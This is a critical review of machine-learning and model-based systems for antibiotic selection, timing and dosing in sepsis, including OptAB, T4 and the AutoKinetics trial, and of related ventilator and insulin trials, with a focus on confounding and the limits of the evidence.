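Doctors have to choose the first antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism, and they then need about two days to judge whether it is working. Two systems trained on ICU records address these decisions. OptAB recommends which antibiotic to give and T4 recommends when to give one, but neither recommends a dose.

### How OptAB picks a drug

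Wendland, Schenkel-Häger and colleagues presented OptAB in *An optimal antibiotic selection framework for Sepsis patients using Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024). OptAB chooses among six options, which are vancomycin, ceftriaxone and piperacillin-tazobactam, alone or in pairs. For each option, it forecasts the patient's SOFA score over the next 48 hours, along with creatinine as a sign of kidney harm, and bilirubin and alanine transaminase as signs of liver harm. It picks the option with the lowest predicted SOFA score at 48 hours, and chooses again every 24 hours using new measurements.

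OptAB applies safety limits to its choice of antibiotic. It warns against vancomycin if creatinine exceeds 2 mg/dl or the patient has an acute kidney injury, and against ceftriaxone if bilirubin is about twice, or alanine transaminase five times, the upper limit of normal. No accepted liver limits exist for ceftriaxone, so the researchers took these from tuberculosis treatment. OptAB also excludes any drug that the organism has resisted in laboratory tests.

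The forecasts come from a neural differential equation. Most of the systems described so far cut a patient's course into blocks, but OptAB keeps a hidden state x, a list of numbers that summarises the patient and changes continuously:

x(t) = x(t₀) + ∫ F(x(s)) dX(s)

The integral runs from the start, t₀, to the present, t. X is the path traced by all the measurements and treatments so far, and F is a neural network that determines how far the hidden state moves when those measurements or treatments change. A blood result therefore shifts the state when it arrives, and the model doesn't need an invented value for every block without one. The researchers still rounded all times to the hour because finer timing needed too much computer memory. A second network starts from the current state and runs forward without new measurements, assuming the drug stays the same.

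Unlike reinforcement learning, OptAB has no return and no Q-learning updates, so an overestimate at one step cannot spread to earlier ones. Its forecasts are also easier to check, because a doctor can compare a predicted creatinine with the next blood test. However, OptAB doesn't plan beyond the next review. Doctors often start with a broad drug because they expect to narrow the treatment once a culture result arrives, but OptAB's forecast includes no later decisions, so it leaves out the benefit of that plan.

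### When a drug changes its own confounder

Vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and doctors often stop it when creatinine rises. Creatinine is then both a result of earlier treatment and a reason for later treatment decisions, which produces **time-dependent confounding**. In an invented example, 1,000 patients start vancomycin, creatinine has risen in 300 of them by the second day, and continuing the drug after that makes no difference to the kidneys.

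| Creatinine on day two | Vancomycin continued | Drug switched |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 60 patients, 24 kidney failures (40%) | 240 patients, 96 kidney failures (40%) |
| Normal | 630 patients, 63 kidney failures (10%) | 70 patients, 7 kidney failures (10%) |
| All | 690 patients, 87 kidney failures (13%) | 310 patients, 103 kidney failures (33%) |

In the bottom row, continuing vancomycin seems to protect the kidneys, but this apparent benefit disappears among patients with the same creatinine on day two. Adjusting for day-two creatinine would be wrong, however, when evaluating the decision to start vancomycin on day one, because the drug may have caused some of the raised values and the adjustment would hide that harm.

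OptAB tries to solve this during training. One output of the network forecasts the patient's measurements, and another tries to guess from the hidden state which drug comes next. Training makes the following as small as possible:

forecast error − μ × error in guessing the drug

The minus sign means that training rewards the network when its hidden state does not predict the next drug. Patients on different drugs should then be comparable in everything the state contains, much as they would be in a randomised trial. But creatinine predicts both the next drug and future kidney function, so removing it from the state also removes information that the forecast needs. The weight μ sets the trade-off between comparability and forecast accuracy. Whatever the value of μ, the method can balance patients only on variables the hospital recorded.

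### The patients and the forecasts

Wendland and colleagues started with 26,111 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and ended with 2,842 for training and 711 for testing, partly because they excluded everyone who had also received an antibiotic other than the three being compared. This keeps the effects of other drugs out of the comparison, but it uses later events to decide who enters the study. If ceftriaxone fails and doctors switch to a stronger drug that is not among the three, the patient is excluded, while patients who recovered on ceftriaxone remain. The forecasts for all three drugs may therefore be too optimistic, especially for the drug that fails most often.

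Wendland and colleagues report squared errors as a share of each variable's variance, so an error of 100% is no better than always predicting the average. With at least one hour of data, OptAB forecast the SOFA score for the next four to five hours with an error below 15%. With more data, the error stayed below 15% for 10–15 hours, but after 15–20 hours of observation that range shrank to 5–7 hours. OptAB's choice of drug depends on its forecast at 48 hours, far beyond these ranges. Even the short forecasts are less impressive than they look, because the score uses the worst values of the previous 24 hours and so changes slowly. Repeating the latest score would also work well for a few hours.

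Creatinine forecasts had errors of 15–30% over long periods once the model had 15 hours of data. Errors for alanine transaminase often exceeded 50%, partly because a few patients had extreme values. More than half of the test patients had no alanine transaminase measurement, and the same was true of bilirubin.

The researchers also tested the model on AmsterdamUMCdb. Its forecasts of SOFA and creatinine were less accurate there, but its forecasts of the two liver tests were more accurate, probably because the Dutch staff measured them more often. Of the 6,285 Amsterdam patients with sepsis, 364 had received ceftriaxone, 35 vancomycin and none piperacillin-tazobactam. The database also has no culture results. This test therefore covers how well the forecasts work in another hospital, mostly for patients on ceftriaxone, and hardly covers the choice between drugs.

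By OptAB's own forecasts, its choices improved the Boston test patients' SOFA scores at 48 hours by an average of only 0.15 points within the safety limits and 0.22 points without them. Picking the lowest of six forecasts could produce a gain of this size even if all six options were equally good. In that case, independent forecast errors with a standard deviation of 0.17 points would make the lowest forecast about 0.22 points too low on average. The largest predicted gain, about one point, came after 18 hours, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own statement that doctors cannot reliably judge an antibiotic before 48 hours.

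### Forecasts that nobody can check

Each patient received only one treatment, so OptAB's forecasts for the other five options cannot be checked against the records. Wendland and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two substitutes for that check.

The first is agreement with known side effects. For a sample of test patients, OptAB forecast blood tests under vancomycin and under ceftriaxone. Predicted creatinine tended to be higher under vancomycin, and predicted liver values tended to be higher under ceftriaxone, which can injure the liver. This shows that the forecasts depend on the drug, but confounding could produce the same pattern. Among the Boston patients, the 90-day death rate was 41% for vancomycin and 36% for ceftriaxone, so vancomycin may have gone to sicker patients whose kidneys would have deteriorated on either drug. The check also covers only side effects, while OptAB chooses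 drugs mainly by how well they seem to treat sepsis.

The researchers also counted how often OptAB would have avoided a harmful drug. Of 409 test patients who received vancomycin, 125 had a kidney injury when treatment began or developed one later. OptAB's preferred treatment left out vancomycin for 49 of the 125. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often OptAB left out vancomycin for the other 284 patients. A simple rule based on current creatinine would also have identified the patients whose injury was already visible. For ceftriaxone, OptAB left out the drug for only 7 of 64 patients with signs of liver injury.

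The second substitute is matching. The researchers paired each patient who had not received the drug OptAB preferred with the most similar patient who had, then compared OptAB's forecast for the first patient with the measured SOFA scores of the second. The average gap was 1.5 to 2.0 points, while pairs of similar patients who had received the same treatment differed by 1.8 to 3.1 points. Wendland and colleagues conclude that hidden confounders bias the forecasts slightly or not at all.

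That conclusion doesn't follow, because the matching uses the same recorded measurements as the model. Suppose doctors gave ceftriaxone mostly for urinary infections and piperacillin-tazobactam mostly for abdominal ones, and the data don't include the site of infection. OptAB may then advise ceftriaxone for a patient with an abdominal infection. The most similar patient on ceftriaxone probably had a urinary infection and recovered as forecast. OptAB then passes the test, even though ceftriaxone alone doesn't work against some of the bacteria common in abdominal infections.

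The smaller gap for the forecasts is also unsurprising. Two patients who each vary around the same average differ from one another by about 1.4 times as much as either differs from that average. So a forecast that only gave the average for similar patients would be closer to a real patient than another real patient would be. A gap of 1.5 points is also ten times the benefit that OptAB predicts at 48 hours.

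### What the doctor knew about the infection

Hidden confounding is a particular problem for antibiotics because doctors choose them largely by the suspected site of infection and the likely organism. OptAB's inputs include neither the site nor the patient's allergies. The researchers selected the inputs that change over time by how closely they correlated with the SOFA score. This method finds signs of organ failure, but it doesn't test whether a variable influences the choice of drug, as a confounder must. Neither temperature nor white blood cell count was selected.

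The effect can be strong. In the Boston data, 14% of sepsis patients treated with cefazolin died within 90 days, compared with 50% of those treated with cefepime. Wendland and colleagues suspect that many of the cefazolin patients did not have severe sepsis, or received the drug for something else, such as a skin infection. They left both drugs out of OptAB. The same kind of selection presumably affects the three remaining drugs to a lesser degree.

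One of the paper's examples suggests that this matters. A patient with a SOFA score of 10 received vancomycin with piperacillin-tazobactam, and no culture ever identified an organism. OptAB would have given vancomycin alone. But vancomycin acts on only one of the two main groups of bacteria and doesn't work against *E. coli*, a common cause of sepsis. Doctors who gave vancomycin alone may have had reason to suspect a bacterium that it kills. If the data don't include that reason, vancomycin alone can look sufficient for patients whose infections it might not treat.

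Culture results take two or three days in these databases, and in 30–70% of sepsis patients no organism is ever found. A doctor who narrows the treatment on day three has often learned that a simple drug will kill the organism, while one who broadens it may have learned that the organism is resistant. If the data lack these results, narrow drugs look better than they are and broad ones look worse.

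Earlier treatment has a similar effect. A patient who arrives in the ICU after three days of failed antibiotics on the ward is likely to receive a broader drug and to do badly. A penicillin allergy changes the choice of drug but probably has little direct effect on survival, so it may cause little confounding. However, a system with no record of a severe allergy could recommend the drug that triggers it.

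Choosing doses would be harder still. Doctors reduce the doses of many antibiotics when the kidneys fail, and patients with failing kidneys die more often. A model with a poor measure of kidney function could wrongly estimate that small doses increase mortality and recommend larger ones for the patients least able to clear the drug. In the French piperacillin study, the same confounder could instead make low concentrations look safest, even though higher doses raise concentrations.

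Some harm from antibiotics also falls on people who are not in the record, because resistant bacteria can spread to later patients. Following guidelines, OptAB advises doctors to reduce treatment when the SOFA score has fallen for 48 hours, but the score it minimises has no term for resistance. If a broader drug lowers the predicted score by a tenth of a point, OptAB will recommend it regardless of the harm to later patients. Adding a penalty for resistance would help, but individual patients' records don't contain the information needed to set its size.

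### T4 and the timing of treatment

Sepsis guidelines have recommended antibiotics within an hour for every patient with suspected sepsis. Some specialists object that this exposes people without a bacterial infection to harm. Liu, Hunold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating treatment effects for time-to-treatment antibiotic stewardship in sepsis*, developed T4 to tailor the timing to the patient. (They are not the team behind EZ-Vent.) T4 treats 18 antibiotics as one treatment that the patient either receives or does not. For each coming three-hour step, it estimates

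δ = predicted SOFA with antibiotics − predicted SOFA without

A negative δ favours giving antibiotics. T4 takes the better option at each step, feeds its own prediction into the next step and continues for 9 to 21 hours. Like OptAB, it forecasts outcomes and then chooses, instead of learning Q-values. It considers one step at a time, so it can miss a treatment sequence that starts badly and ends well.

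To reduce confounding, T4 estimates each patient's probability of receiving a given treatment, called a propensity score. During training, it adds to each small batch patients who had similar scores but received different treatment. Liu and colleagues tested this matching on artificial data for which they knew the true effects. It reduced the error over three steps from 2.44 to 2.36, or about 3%. In a second test, which combined real measurements from MIMIC-III with simulated treatments and outcomes, T4's error was 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the best competing method. The simulated treatments in both tests depended only on measurements given to T4, so neither test included a hidden confounder.

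T4 also estimates its uncertainty by repeating each prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much δ varies. It recommends antibiotics only if the whole 95% interval is below zero, recommends against them if it is entirely above zero, and warns the doctor if the variation is too large. On the artificial data, withholding the most uncertain recommendations reduced the error faster than withholding recommendations at random.

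On real patients, the estimated uncertainty hardly grew with time. The average standard deviation of δ was 0.0398 at the third step and 0.0401 at the sixth, while the squared error of the SOFA forecasts rose from 0.17 for three-step forecasts to 0.28 for six-step forecasts. Part of that error is chance variation between patients, which the standard deviation of δ doesn't measure, but the contrast still suggests that the intervals are too narrow for later steps. The intervals also don't account for confounding, because every version of the network learns from the same records.

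For the main result, the researchers matched each patient whose doctors had chosen different timing from T4's to the most similar patient whose timing agreed, then compared deaths. Mortality was below average in the group that agreed and above average in the other. This held in MIMIC-III, where 15% of the patients died within 30 days, and in AmsterdamUMCdb, where 31% did. Because the two databases come from different countries, a quirk of one is less likely to explain the result. But the comparison has the same weakness as VentPilot's, and it would need a similar analysis of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the difference. One possible confounder is how obvious the infection was, because doctors who took a long time to recognise it probably also delayed other treatment, such as draining an abscess.

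T4 is also poorly suited to settling the argument about the first hour. Its three-hour time steps cannot distinguish a dose given after one hour from one given after two. Its recommendations begin after a baseline period of up to 48 hours in the ICU, by which time doctors have usually made the decision the guideline covers. The study's definition of sepsis requires both antibiotics and blood cultures, so every patient in the main group had received antibiotics at some point. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison of deaths in patients with only suspected sepsis and found the same pattern, but confounding would be similar in that group.

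### No dosing policy learned from records

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no antibiotic-dosing policy learned from patient records by offline reinforcement learning, though one may exist. *From Data to Decisions*, a review of AI methods against antibiotic resistance, mentions reinforcement learning that made reasonable antibiotic recommendations in sepsis, but recommending a drug is different from setting its dose. A sepsis simulator common in this field, described in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), models only whether antibiotics are given, not their dose.

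Reinforcement learning can handle doses. Sujee Lee (2024) used it offline on MIMIC-III to set doses of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* did something similar for steroids. Antibiotic doses may be harder to learn partly because of a lack of overlap, meaning that the records contain few patients who received non-standard doses. Wendland and colleagues wanted to optimise doses but could not, because Boston doctors had mostly given standard ones, even though guidelines recommend adjusting vancomycin to the individual.

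Vancomycin is the antibiotic whose dosing has been studied most, and some of this work uses simulators instead of patient records. In *Reinforcement Learning for Pharmacometrics*, a 2024 conference poster, Wieler, Wiens and colleagues gave 10,000 simulated people random starting doses between 20 and 35 mg per kilogram. They calculated the resulting concentrations from equations for how the body distributes and removes the drug. A neural network then learned which dose earned the most reward for keeping concentrations in the recommended range. Random doses rule out confounding, but the simulated people had the ages, weights and creatinine values of the general population, not of ICU patients.

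The policy earned more reward than standard doses, even with doses capped at 3,000 mg, but Wieler and colleagues found it extremely sensitive to the choice of reward. The reward they chose led to higher doses to keep patients in the ideal range for longer, while others led to low doses to avoid side effects. The policy also chose only the first dose, not the sequence of adjustments that reinforcement learning is meant for.

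Mao, Xie and colleagues (2024) used patient data to build the simulator in *A Reinforcement Learning (RL)-Motivated Simulation Framework for Evaluating Vancomycin Dosing Strategies*. They compared a strategy that aimed for low vancomycin exposure with one that aimed for high exposure. The two performed about equally without random noise. When noise was added, the low-exposure strategy received slightly more reward, but the high-exposure strategy gave steadier results. Because the patients are simulated, these results depend on how well the underlying model predicts drug concentrations.

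Other systems learn from records but only predict concentrations. Nephrocast-V, which Ghanbari, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained on patients in San Diego ICUs, predicts the trough concentration (the level just before the next dose) two days ahead. Its average error was 3.15 mg per litre, compared with 3.06 for pharmacists using dosing software. It placed 56% of 81 test measurements in the right category (too low, on target or too high), and the pharmacists placed 57%. Since 60% of the measurements were on target, always predicting "on target" would have been right more often than either. More importantly, Nephrocast-V identified only 2 of the 15 levels that were too high, and the pharmacists identified none.

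In *DeepTDM*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on data from 727 Korean patients. Its typical error in the hospital that supplied the data was 6.7 mg per litre, which is more than the width of the target range (15–20 mg per litre). On MIMIC-IV, a dataset from Boston, its predictions were worse than always guessing the average concentration until the researchers retrained it on a tenth of that data. This is a clear case of distribution shift between hospitals, though correcting it took fairly little data. A trial is under way, but it compares predicted concentrations with measured ones and does not test whether patients do better.

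Both systems use their predictions to recommend dosing. Nephrocast-V tries doses up to 1,500 mg above or below the current one, in steps of 250 mg, until the predicted trough reaches the target. DeepTDM lists the combinations of dose and interval predicted to keep the trough in range. Ghanbari and colleagues report that troughs were closer to the target when pharmacists' doses were closer to the model's. This is another comparison based on patients whose care happened to match the model's advice.

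Predicting a drug's concentration under the usual dose is also easier than predicting it under a different one. Pharmacists lower the dose when a patient's kidneys fail, but the drug still accumulates, so low doses often accompany high concentrations in the records. A network trained only on such records may underestimate how much a higher dose would raise the concentration. Mao and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by building a two-compartment model of the drug's movement through the body into their network, so the network does not have to learn the link between dose and concentration from the records alone. Ordinary dosing software uses similar equations and has already been tested in randomised trials.

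## AutoKinetics: antibiotic dosing advice in a randomised trial

AutoKinetics is dosing software that feeds live hospital records into published models of how drugs move through the body. It does not learn a policy from doctors' past treatment decisions. But its developers have tested it in a randomised trial, which nobody has done with VentAI, VentPilot or OptAB. The trial shows what testing dosing advice at the bedside involves.

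### From a dose to a concentration

The simplest dosing model treats the body as one compartment, like a tank that slowly drains. A dose of D milligrams spreads through a volume of V litres, and the body clears the drug from CL litres every hour. After t hours, the concentration is

C(t) = (D / V) e^(−t × CL / V)

If a hypothetical patient with a volume of distribution (V) of 40 litres and a clearance (CL) of 4 litres per hour receives 400 mg, the concentration starts at 10 mg per litre and falls to 4.5 after eight hours. Researchers estimate from earlier patients how V and CL vary with characteristics such as weight and kidney function, so the software can predict concentrations before the first dose.

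The effect of some antibiotics depends on total exposure, measured as the area under the concentration-time curve (AUC). Once repeated dosing reaches steady state, the AUC for one day is the daily dose divided by CL. To reach an AUC of 125 mg·h per litre, this patient would need 500 mg a day.

Now suppose the laboratory measures 2.0 mg per litre at eight hours instead of the predicted 4.5. A clearance of 8.0 would explain that exactly, but it is twice the expected value, and the measurement may be slightly wrong. Bayesian updating balances the two by choosing the clearance that minimises

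(ln CL − ln 4)² / 0.4² + (ln 2 − ln C(8))² / 0.2²

The first term penalises a clearance far from what is usual for such patients, and the second penalises a poor fit to the measurement. The spread between patients is 0.4 and the measurement error is 0.2, both on a logarithmic scale. The estimated clearance is about 7.5, and the advised dose rises to 940 mg a day. If the measurement error were twice as large, the estimate would be only 6.3. The method also depends on accurate records. If a nurse drew the blood at ten hours but the record gives eight, a patient whose true clearance is 6.4 appears to have a clearance of 8.0.

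A measured concentration can greatly improve the predictions. *Predictive performance of an antibiotic precision dosing software program*, a 2026 study of a similar program called ID-ODS, compared predicted and measured concentrations in 81 critically ill patients on beta-lactams, the antibiotic family that includes penicillins and meropenem. The median error was −35% before the program had a measurement from the patient and −3.6% afterwards.

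Such models also rely on old data, but they are less exposed to confounding than a learned policy because their equation already links dose to concentration. The equation can still be wrong for a particular group of patients, and it cannot show whether a higher concentration would help them.

### How the trial worked

*Right Dose Right Now* (Roggeveen, Fleuren and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to test AutoKinetics in two Amsterdam hospitals on the antibiotics vancomycin, ciprofloxacin, meropenem and ceftriaxone. The researchers chose a published model for each drug and calibrated it before use. They expected 60% of patients on standard doses to miss the target concentration and hoped to halve that share. To test for that reduction, they needed 42 patients per group for each drug, or 336 in all.

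Adults in intensive care could join if they had a suspected or confirmed infection and either raised lactate or a need for vasopressors. The software randomly assigned them to AutoKinetics or standard dosing, balancing the groups by hospital, sex and age. Treatment could not wait, so the hospitals asked for consent afterwards, within 48 hours. In the AutoKinetics group, doctors saw a graph of predicted concentrations with an advised dose and interval. The researchers asked them to check it at least once per shift, and trained new staff at the start of each rotation.

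*Right dose, right now* (Roggeveen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospitals enrolled 349 patients between February 2018 and March 2020 and obtained consent for 252. Of these, 132 were in the AutoKinetics group and 120 in the control group. The COVID-19 pandemic ended the trial at about 75% of its planned size. Recruitment was complete for ciprofloxacin and ceftriaxone, but only 32 patients had joined for vancomycin and 44 for meropenem.

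For three of the four drugs, AutoKinetics had to work without measured concentrations, so it could not correct a poor prediction. The hospitals froze the samples for these drugs and analysed them later for the research. The fourth drug was vancomycin, which the hospitals already measured routinely, reporting the results to doctors.

### One drug out of four

The main outcome was target attainment in the first 24 hours, meaning the share of patients whose antibiotic concentration reached at least 75% of AutoKinetics' target level.

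| Antibiotic | AutoKinetics | Standard dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin | 29 of 42 (69%) | 1 of 29 (3%) |
| Vancomycin | 12 of 12 (100%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Ceftriaxone | 37 of 39 (95%) | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| Meropenem | 12 of 19 (63%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |

The ciprofloxacin result is unlikely to be due to chance. Usable samples were missing for 7 of the 49 patients in the AutoKinetics group and 14 of the 43 controls. Even if all 7 had missed the target and all 14 had reached it, 59% of the AutoKinetics group would have reached the target, compared with 35% of controls. Patients in the AutoKinetics group also reached the target about 26 hours sooner than controls.

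The benefit may have come from higher doses rather than from personalised dosing. The median daily dose of ciprofloxacin was 2,600 mg with AutoKinetics and 1,000 mg without it. In the one-compartment model, 1,000 mg a day can reach the trial's threshold, an AUC of 94, only in patients whose clearance is below about 10.6 litres per hour. A fixed dose of 2,600 mg a day might have done nearly as well as AutoKinetics, but the trial had no such group. Each target was also a minimum with no upper limit, so a patient who received far too much still counted as a success.

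AutoKinetics showed no benefit for the other three drugs. Almost every control patient on vancomycin or ceftriaxone reached the target, which left little room for improvement. Standard doses of meropenem left some room, but the AutoKinetics group did worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roggeveen and colleagues later found that the meropenem model predicted poorly and risked underdosing, while the ceftriaxone model risked overdosing. Both models had passed the team's checks before the trial.

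Doctors rejected fewer than 2% of the recommendations. But they had to type each order into the hospital's system themselves, so the doses they gave may have differed from the advice more often than that.

### Kidneys, length of stay and deaths

| Outcome | AutoKinetics | Standard dosing |
|---|---|---|
| New acute kidney injury | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Median ICU stay | 3.8 days | 3.6 days |
| Median hospital stay | 14.0 days | 12.2 days |
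| Died within 28 days | 34.1% | 40.0% |
| Died within six months | 42.4% | 49.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For deaths within 28 days, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 percentage points fewer with AutoKinetics to 6 points more. The AutoKinetics group may also have had a lower death rate because its patients were less ill at the start. At randomisation, 36% of them had septic shock, compared with 53% of the controls.

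Roggeveen and colleagues conclude that even large dose changes are safe, partly because 44% of the 36 patients who received more than twice the standard dose developed a new kidney injury, compared with 42% of all the controls. But this comparison isn't randomised. AutoKinetics recommends the highest doses for patients who seem to clear the drug fastest, and they tend to have the healthiest kidneys, so similar injury rates could hide some harm. The trial is reassuring about catastrophic harm, but it is too small to rule out a moderate increase in kidney injury for any one drug, especially vancomycin.

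### Why reaching the target need not save lives

Target attainment is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure because it is quicker and easier to change than the outcome patients care about. Improving it may not improve survival, for several reasons.

The right target is often unknown because it depends on the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest drug concentration that stops the patient's bacteria from growing. Doctors rarely know the MIC when treatment starts, so the trial generally used an assumed value of 1 mg per litre. If the true value is 0.25 mg per litre, the AUC of ciprofloxacin needs to reach only 31 instead of 125, and a standard dose may well be enough. *Beta-Lactam Dose Optimisation in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review, notes that real MICs can be much lower than the reference values used in their place. However, Roggeveen and colleagues found that standard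 ciprofloxacin doses also performed poorly against lower targets.

An antibiotic concentration that is sufficient in the blood may also be too low in the lung or in an abscess. The trial measured the total drug in the blood, including the protein-bound portion, which cannot attack bacteria. This matters most for ceftriaxone, whose binding varies widely. Many patients also received a second antibiotic that may have worked on its own, and some may not have had a bacterial infection.

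Observational studies do not settle whether reaching the target improves outcomes. According to the same review, missing the target is not always associated with worse outcomes. Confounding by kidney function, as in the French piperacillin study, could hide a benefit.

Even if the target matters, the effect on survival may be too small for these trials to detect. Suppose reaching the target lowers a patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, which would be a large effect for a change of dose. Raising the share of patients who reach it from 3% to 69%, as AutoKinetics did for ciprofloxacin, would then prevent 3.3 deaths per 100 patients. If 30% of patients would otherwise die, a trial would need about 2,900 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. AutoKinetics had 92 ciprofloxacin patients in both groups combined.

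### Other trials of model-guided dosing

Chai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Achievement of therapeutic antibiotic exposures using Bayesian dosing software*, tested ID-ODS in four ICUs in Brisbane, one of them for children. They measured how long patients took to reach the target antibiotic exposure under ordinary care, then introduced the software and measured again. In the main comparison, of 175 antibiotic courses, the median time was 8.7 hours before the software was introduced and 14.3 hours after, and the difference was not significant.

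That comparison could hardly have shown a benefit, because pharmacists used ID-ODS only for patients who were still off target after 24 hours, and both medians are shorter than that. Among patients off target at 24 hours, the median time to target fell from 96 hours, the longest the study could record, to 36 hours. Doctors accepted all 20 of the software's suggestions, 12 of which were to give the same daily dose more slowly or continuously. In-hospital mortality was about 10% in both periods.

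The fall from 96 to 36 hours is large, but the software may not be the only cause. In the second period, a trained clinician reviewed every patient who was off target, and the doctors might have changed the dose just because they learned that a concentration was too low. A fair test of the software would give both groups the measured concentrations and only one group the calculated advice.

The DOLPHIN trial was larger and randomised. *Model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients* (Ewoldt, Abdulla and colleagues, 2023) describes how eight Dutch hospitals compared standard doses with doses based on measured concentrations and a model. The main outcome was length of stay in intensive care. *Assessment of the practical impact of adjusting beta-lactam dosages*, a meta-analysis, reports that the 189 patients given model-based doses did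 not leave intensive care sooner than the 199 given standard doses.

Advice in DOLPHIN could come as late as 84 hours after a patient's first dose, by which time the most dangerous period might be over. *Exploring the Impact of Model-Informed Precision Dosing on Procalcitonin Concentrations*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that patients joined within 36 hours of their first dose, staff took the first sample within another 36 hours, and a recommendation followed within 12 more. Chai and colleagues add that the trial limited how far the software could change a dose. The delay and this limit are plausible reasons for the result, but better dosing may also do little for length of stay.

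Chai and colleagues also summarise the TARGET trial, in which dosing guided by measured concentrations raised the share of patients above the minimum from 65% to 77% without a confirmed clinical benefit. If reaching the minimum lowers mortality by 5 percentage points, as assumed earlier, that gain would prevent 0.6 deaths per 100 patients. A trial would need about 90,000 patients per group to detect it.

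A simpler alternative to personalised dosing is to give every patient a higher dose. *Standard versus double dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics in critically ill patients* (Horstink, Geel and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for BULLSEYE, a randomised trial that compares standard with double doses in sepsis. If doubling the dose works, personalised dosing software will have to outperform a higher fixed dose, not just the standard one.

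### Ventilator advice from equations and rules

Randomised trials have also tested ventilator advice that does not come from treatment records. The Beacon Care system fits equations for gas exchange and lung mechanics to the patient's own measurements. It then simulates different ventilator settings and suggests those that best balance the risks. Yu and colleagues used similar simulations, or "digital twins", to test learned ventilator policies, whereas Beacon Care uses its simulation to produce the advice.

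Three ICUs in Britain, France and Austria randomised 95 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome during most of the first year of COVID-19 and beyond. All the patients were connected to the system, but doctors saw its advice for only half of them. Driving pressure, the main outcome, averaged 13.8 cmH₂O with the advice and 13.7 cmH₂O without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was −0.34 cmH₂O (95% confidence interval −2.22 to 1.54). Doctors followed about 60% of the advice and changed the breathing rate more than twice as often as they did in the control group.

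Patients in the advice group who were breathing partly for themselves had better oxygenation relative to the support they received (p = 0.037). But the trial had more than 20 secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing so many. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The improvement in carbon dioxide removal was statistically significant only in a subgroup of 31 patients that the researchers defined afterwards. These results are weak evidence that the system improves gas exchange, although it may well do so.

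The trial also shows how hard it is to study ventilation in very ill patients. The researchers could analyse driving pressure in only 67 of the 95 patients, partly because the system could not give advice while a machine was oxygenating a patient's blood outside the body.

REALVENT, whose protocol appeared in July 2026, uses fixed rules instead of a model of each patient. According to *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS*, it will randomise 208 patients in nine Chinese ICUs. For 72 hours, the software will read pressure and flow from the ventilator and alert staff when a reading exceeds a limit, such as 8 ml/kg for tidal volume or 15 cmH₂O for driving pressure. It will also send summaries every four hours and a daily report.

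The main outcome is how often ventilation stays within the four limits that the software monitors. A good result would show that the alerts change what doctors do, but not that patients benefit. When the rules conflict, the protocol leaves the decision to the doctor. The system will log whether staff opened each alert, how long they took and what they changed. If the trial fails, these logs should help to show whether doctors ignored the advice or followed it without benefit.

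### The learned policies that people have tried

Policies learned from records have much less trial evidence. Among 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026, Frost and colleagues found three with prospective tests in people. Those three studies treated 36 people in total, none of them in intensive care.

RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses for type 2 diabetes, is the closest example to hospital drug dosing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. It first learns to predict a patient's glucose, then learns dosing from those predictions and by imitating doctors. In the trial, doctors received its advice on 16 patients on an ordinary ward for five days and adopted 90% of it. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre, with no severe episodes of low glucose.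 However, the trial had no control group, and patients admitted for poorly controlled diabetes would probably improve over five days of supervised treatment anyway.

*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a policy that adjusted the strength of electrical pulses in four people with electrodes implanted in the brain. The tests took place during monthly clinic visits, where the researchers measured tremor, slowness of movement, brain signals and patients' own ratings. The policy controlled symptoms as well as constant stimulation did, and the device used significantly less energy.

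The brain-stimulation data were much better suited to learning than ICU records. Between visits, the team retrained its policies on all the data collected so far, including data from other controllers, and early on a controller could choose stimulation strengths at random within a set range. Random choices avoid confounding by indication and ensure that the data include a variety of treatments. The team also used off-policy evaluation to choose policies for the next visit and could then check the estimates against what happened. They report that the estimates were accurate, but this is little evidence about the accuracy of estimates from records in which doctors chose every treatment.

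The third policy runs in a phone app for men with urinary incontinence after prostate surgery. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, trained it on bladder diaries from 150 patients. The policy adjusts pelvic exercises, fluid intake and toilet times. Over three months, the median number of leaks in 16 users fell from seven a day to four. The study had no control group, and this incontinence often resolves within a year of surgery, so the app's contribution is unknown. Fan and colleagues present the results as exploratory.

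A larger trial, not in the count by Frost and colleagues, is reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025). Ying, Fan and colleagues randomised 149 ward patients at three Shanghai hospitals to insulin doses from a system called iNCDSS or from senior physicians. Six of the researchers had also worked on RL-DITR, and the earlier research they describe closely matches it, so iNCDSS is probably the same system or a successor. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the physicians, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The software met the researchers' preset criterion for being no worse than the physicians, which required the lower end of the interval to be above −6.

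This is the strongest trial evidence so far that a policy, probably one learned from records, can match experienced doctors, but it has limits. Physicians reviewed every dose, though they adopted 98.9% of them, and the three who set the control group's doses were co-authors of the study. The trial also excluded patients with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, who make up much of an ICU's population.

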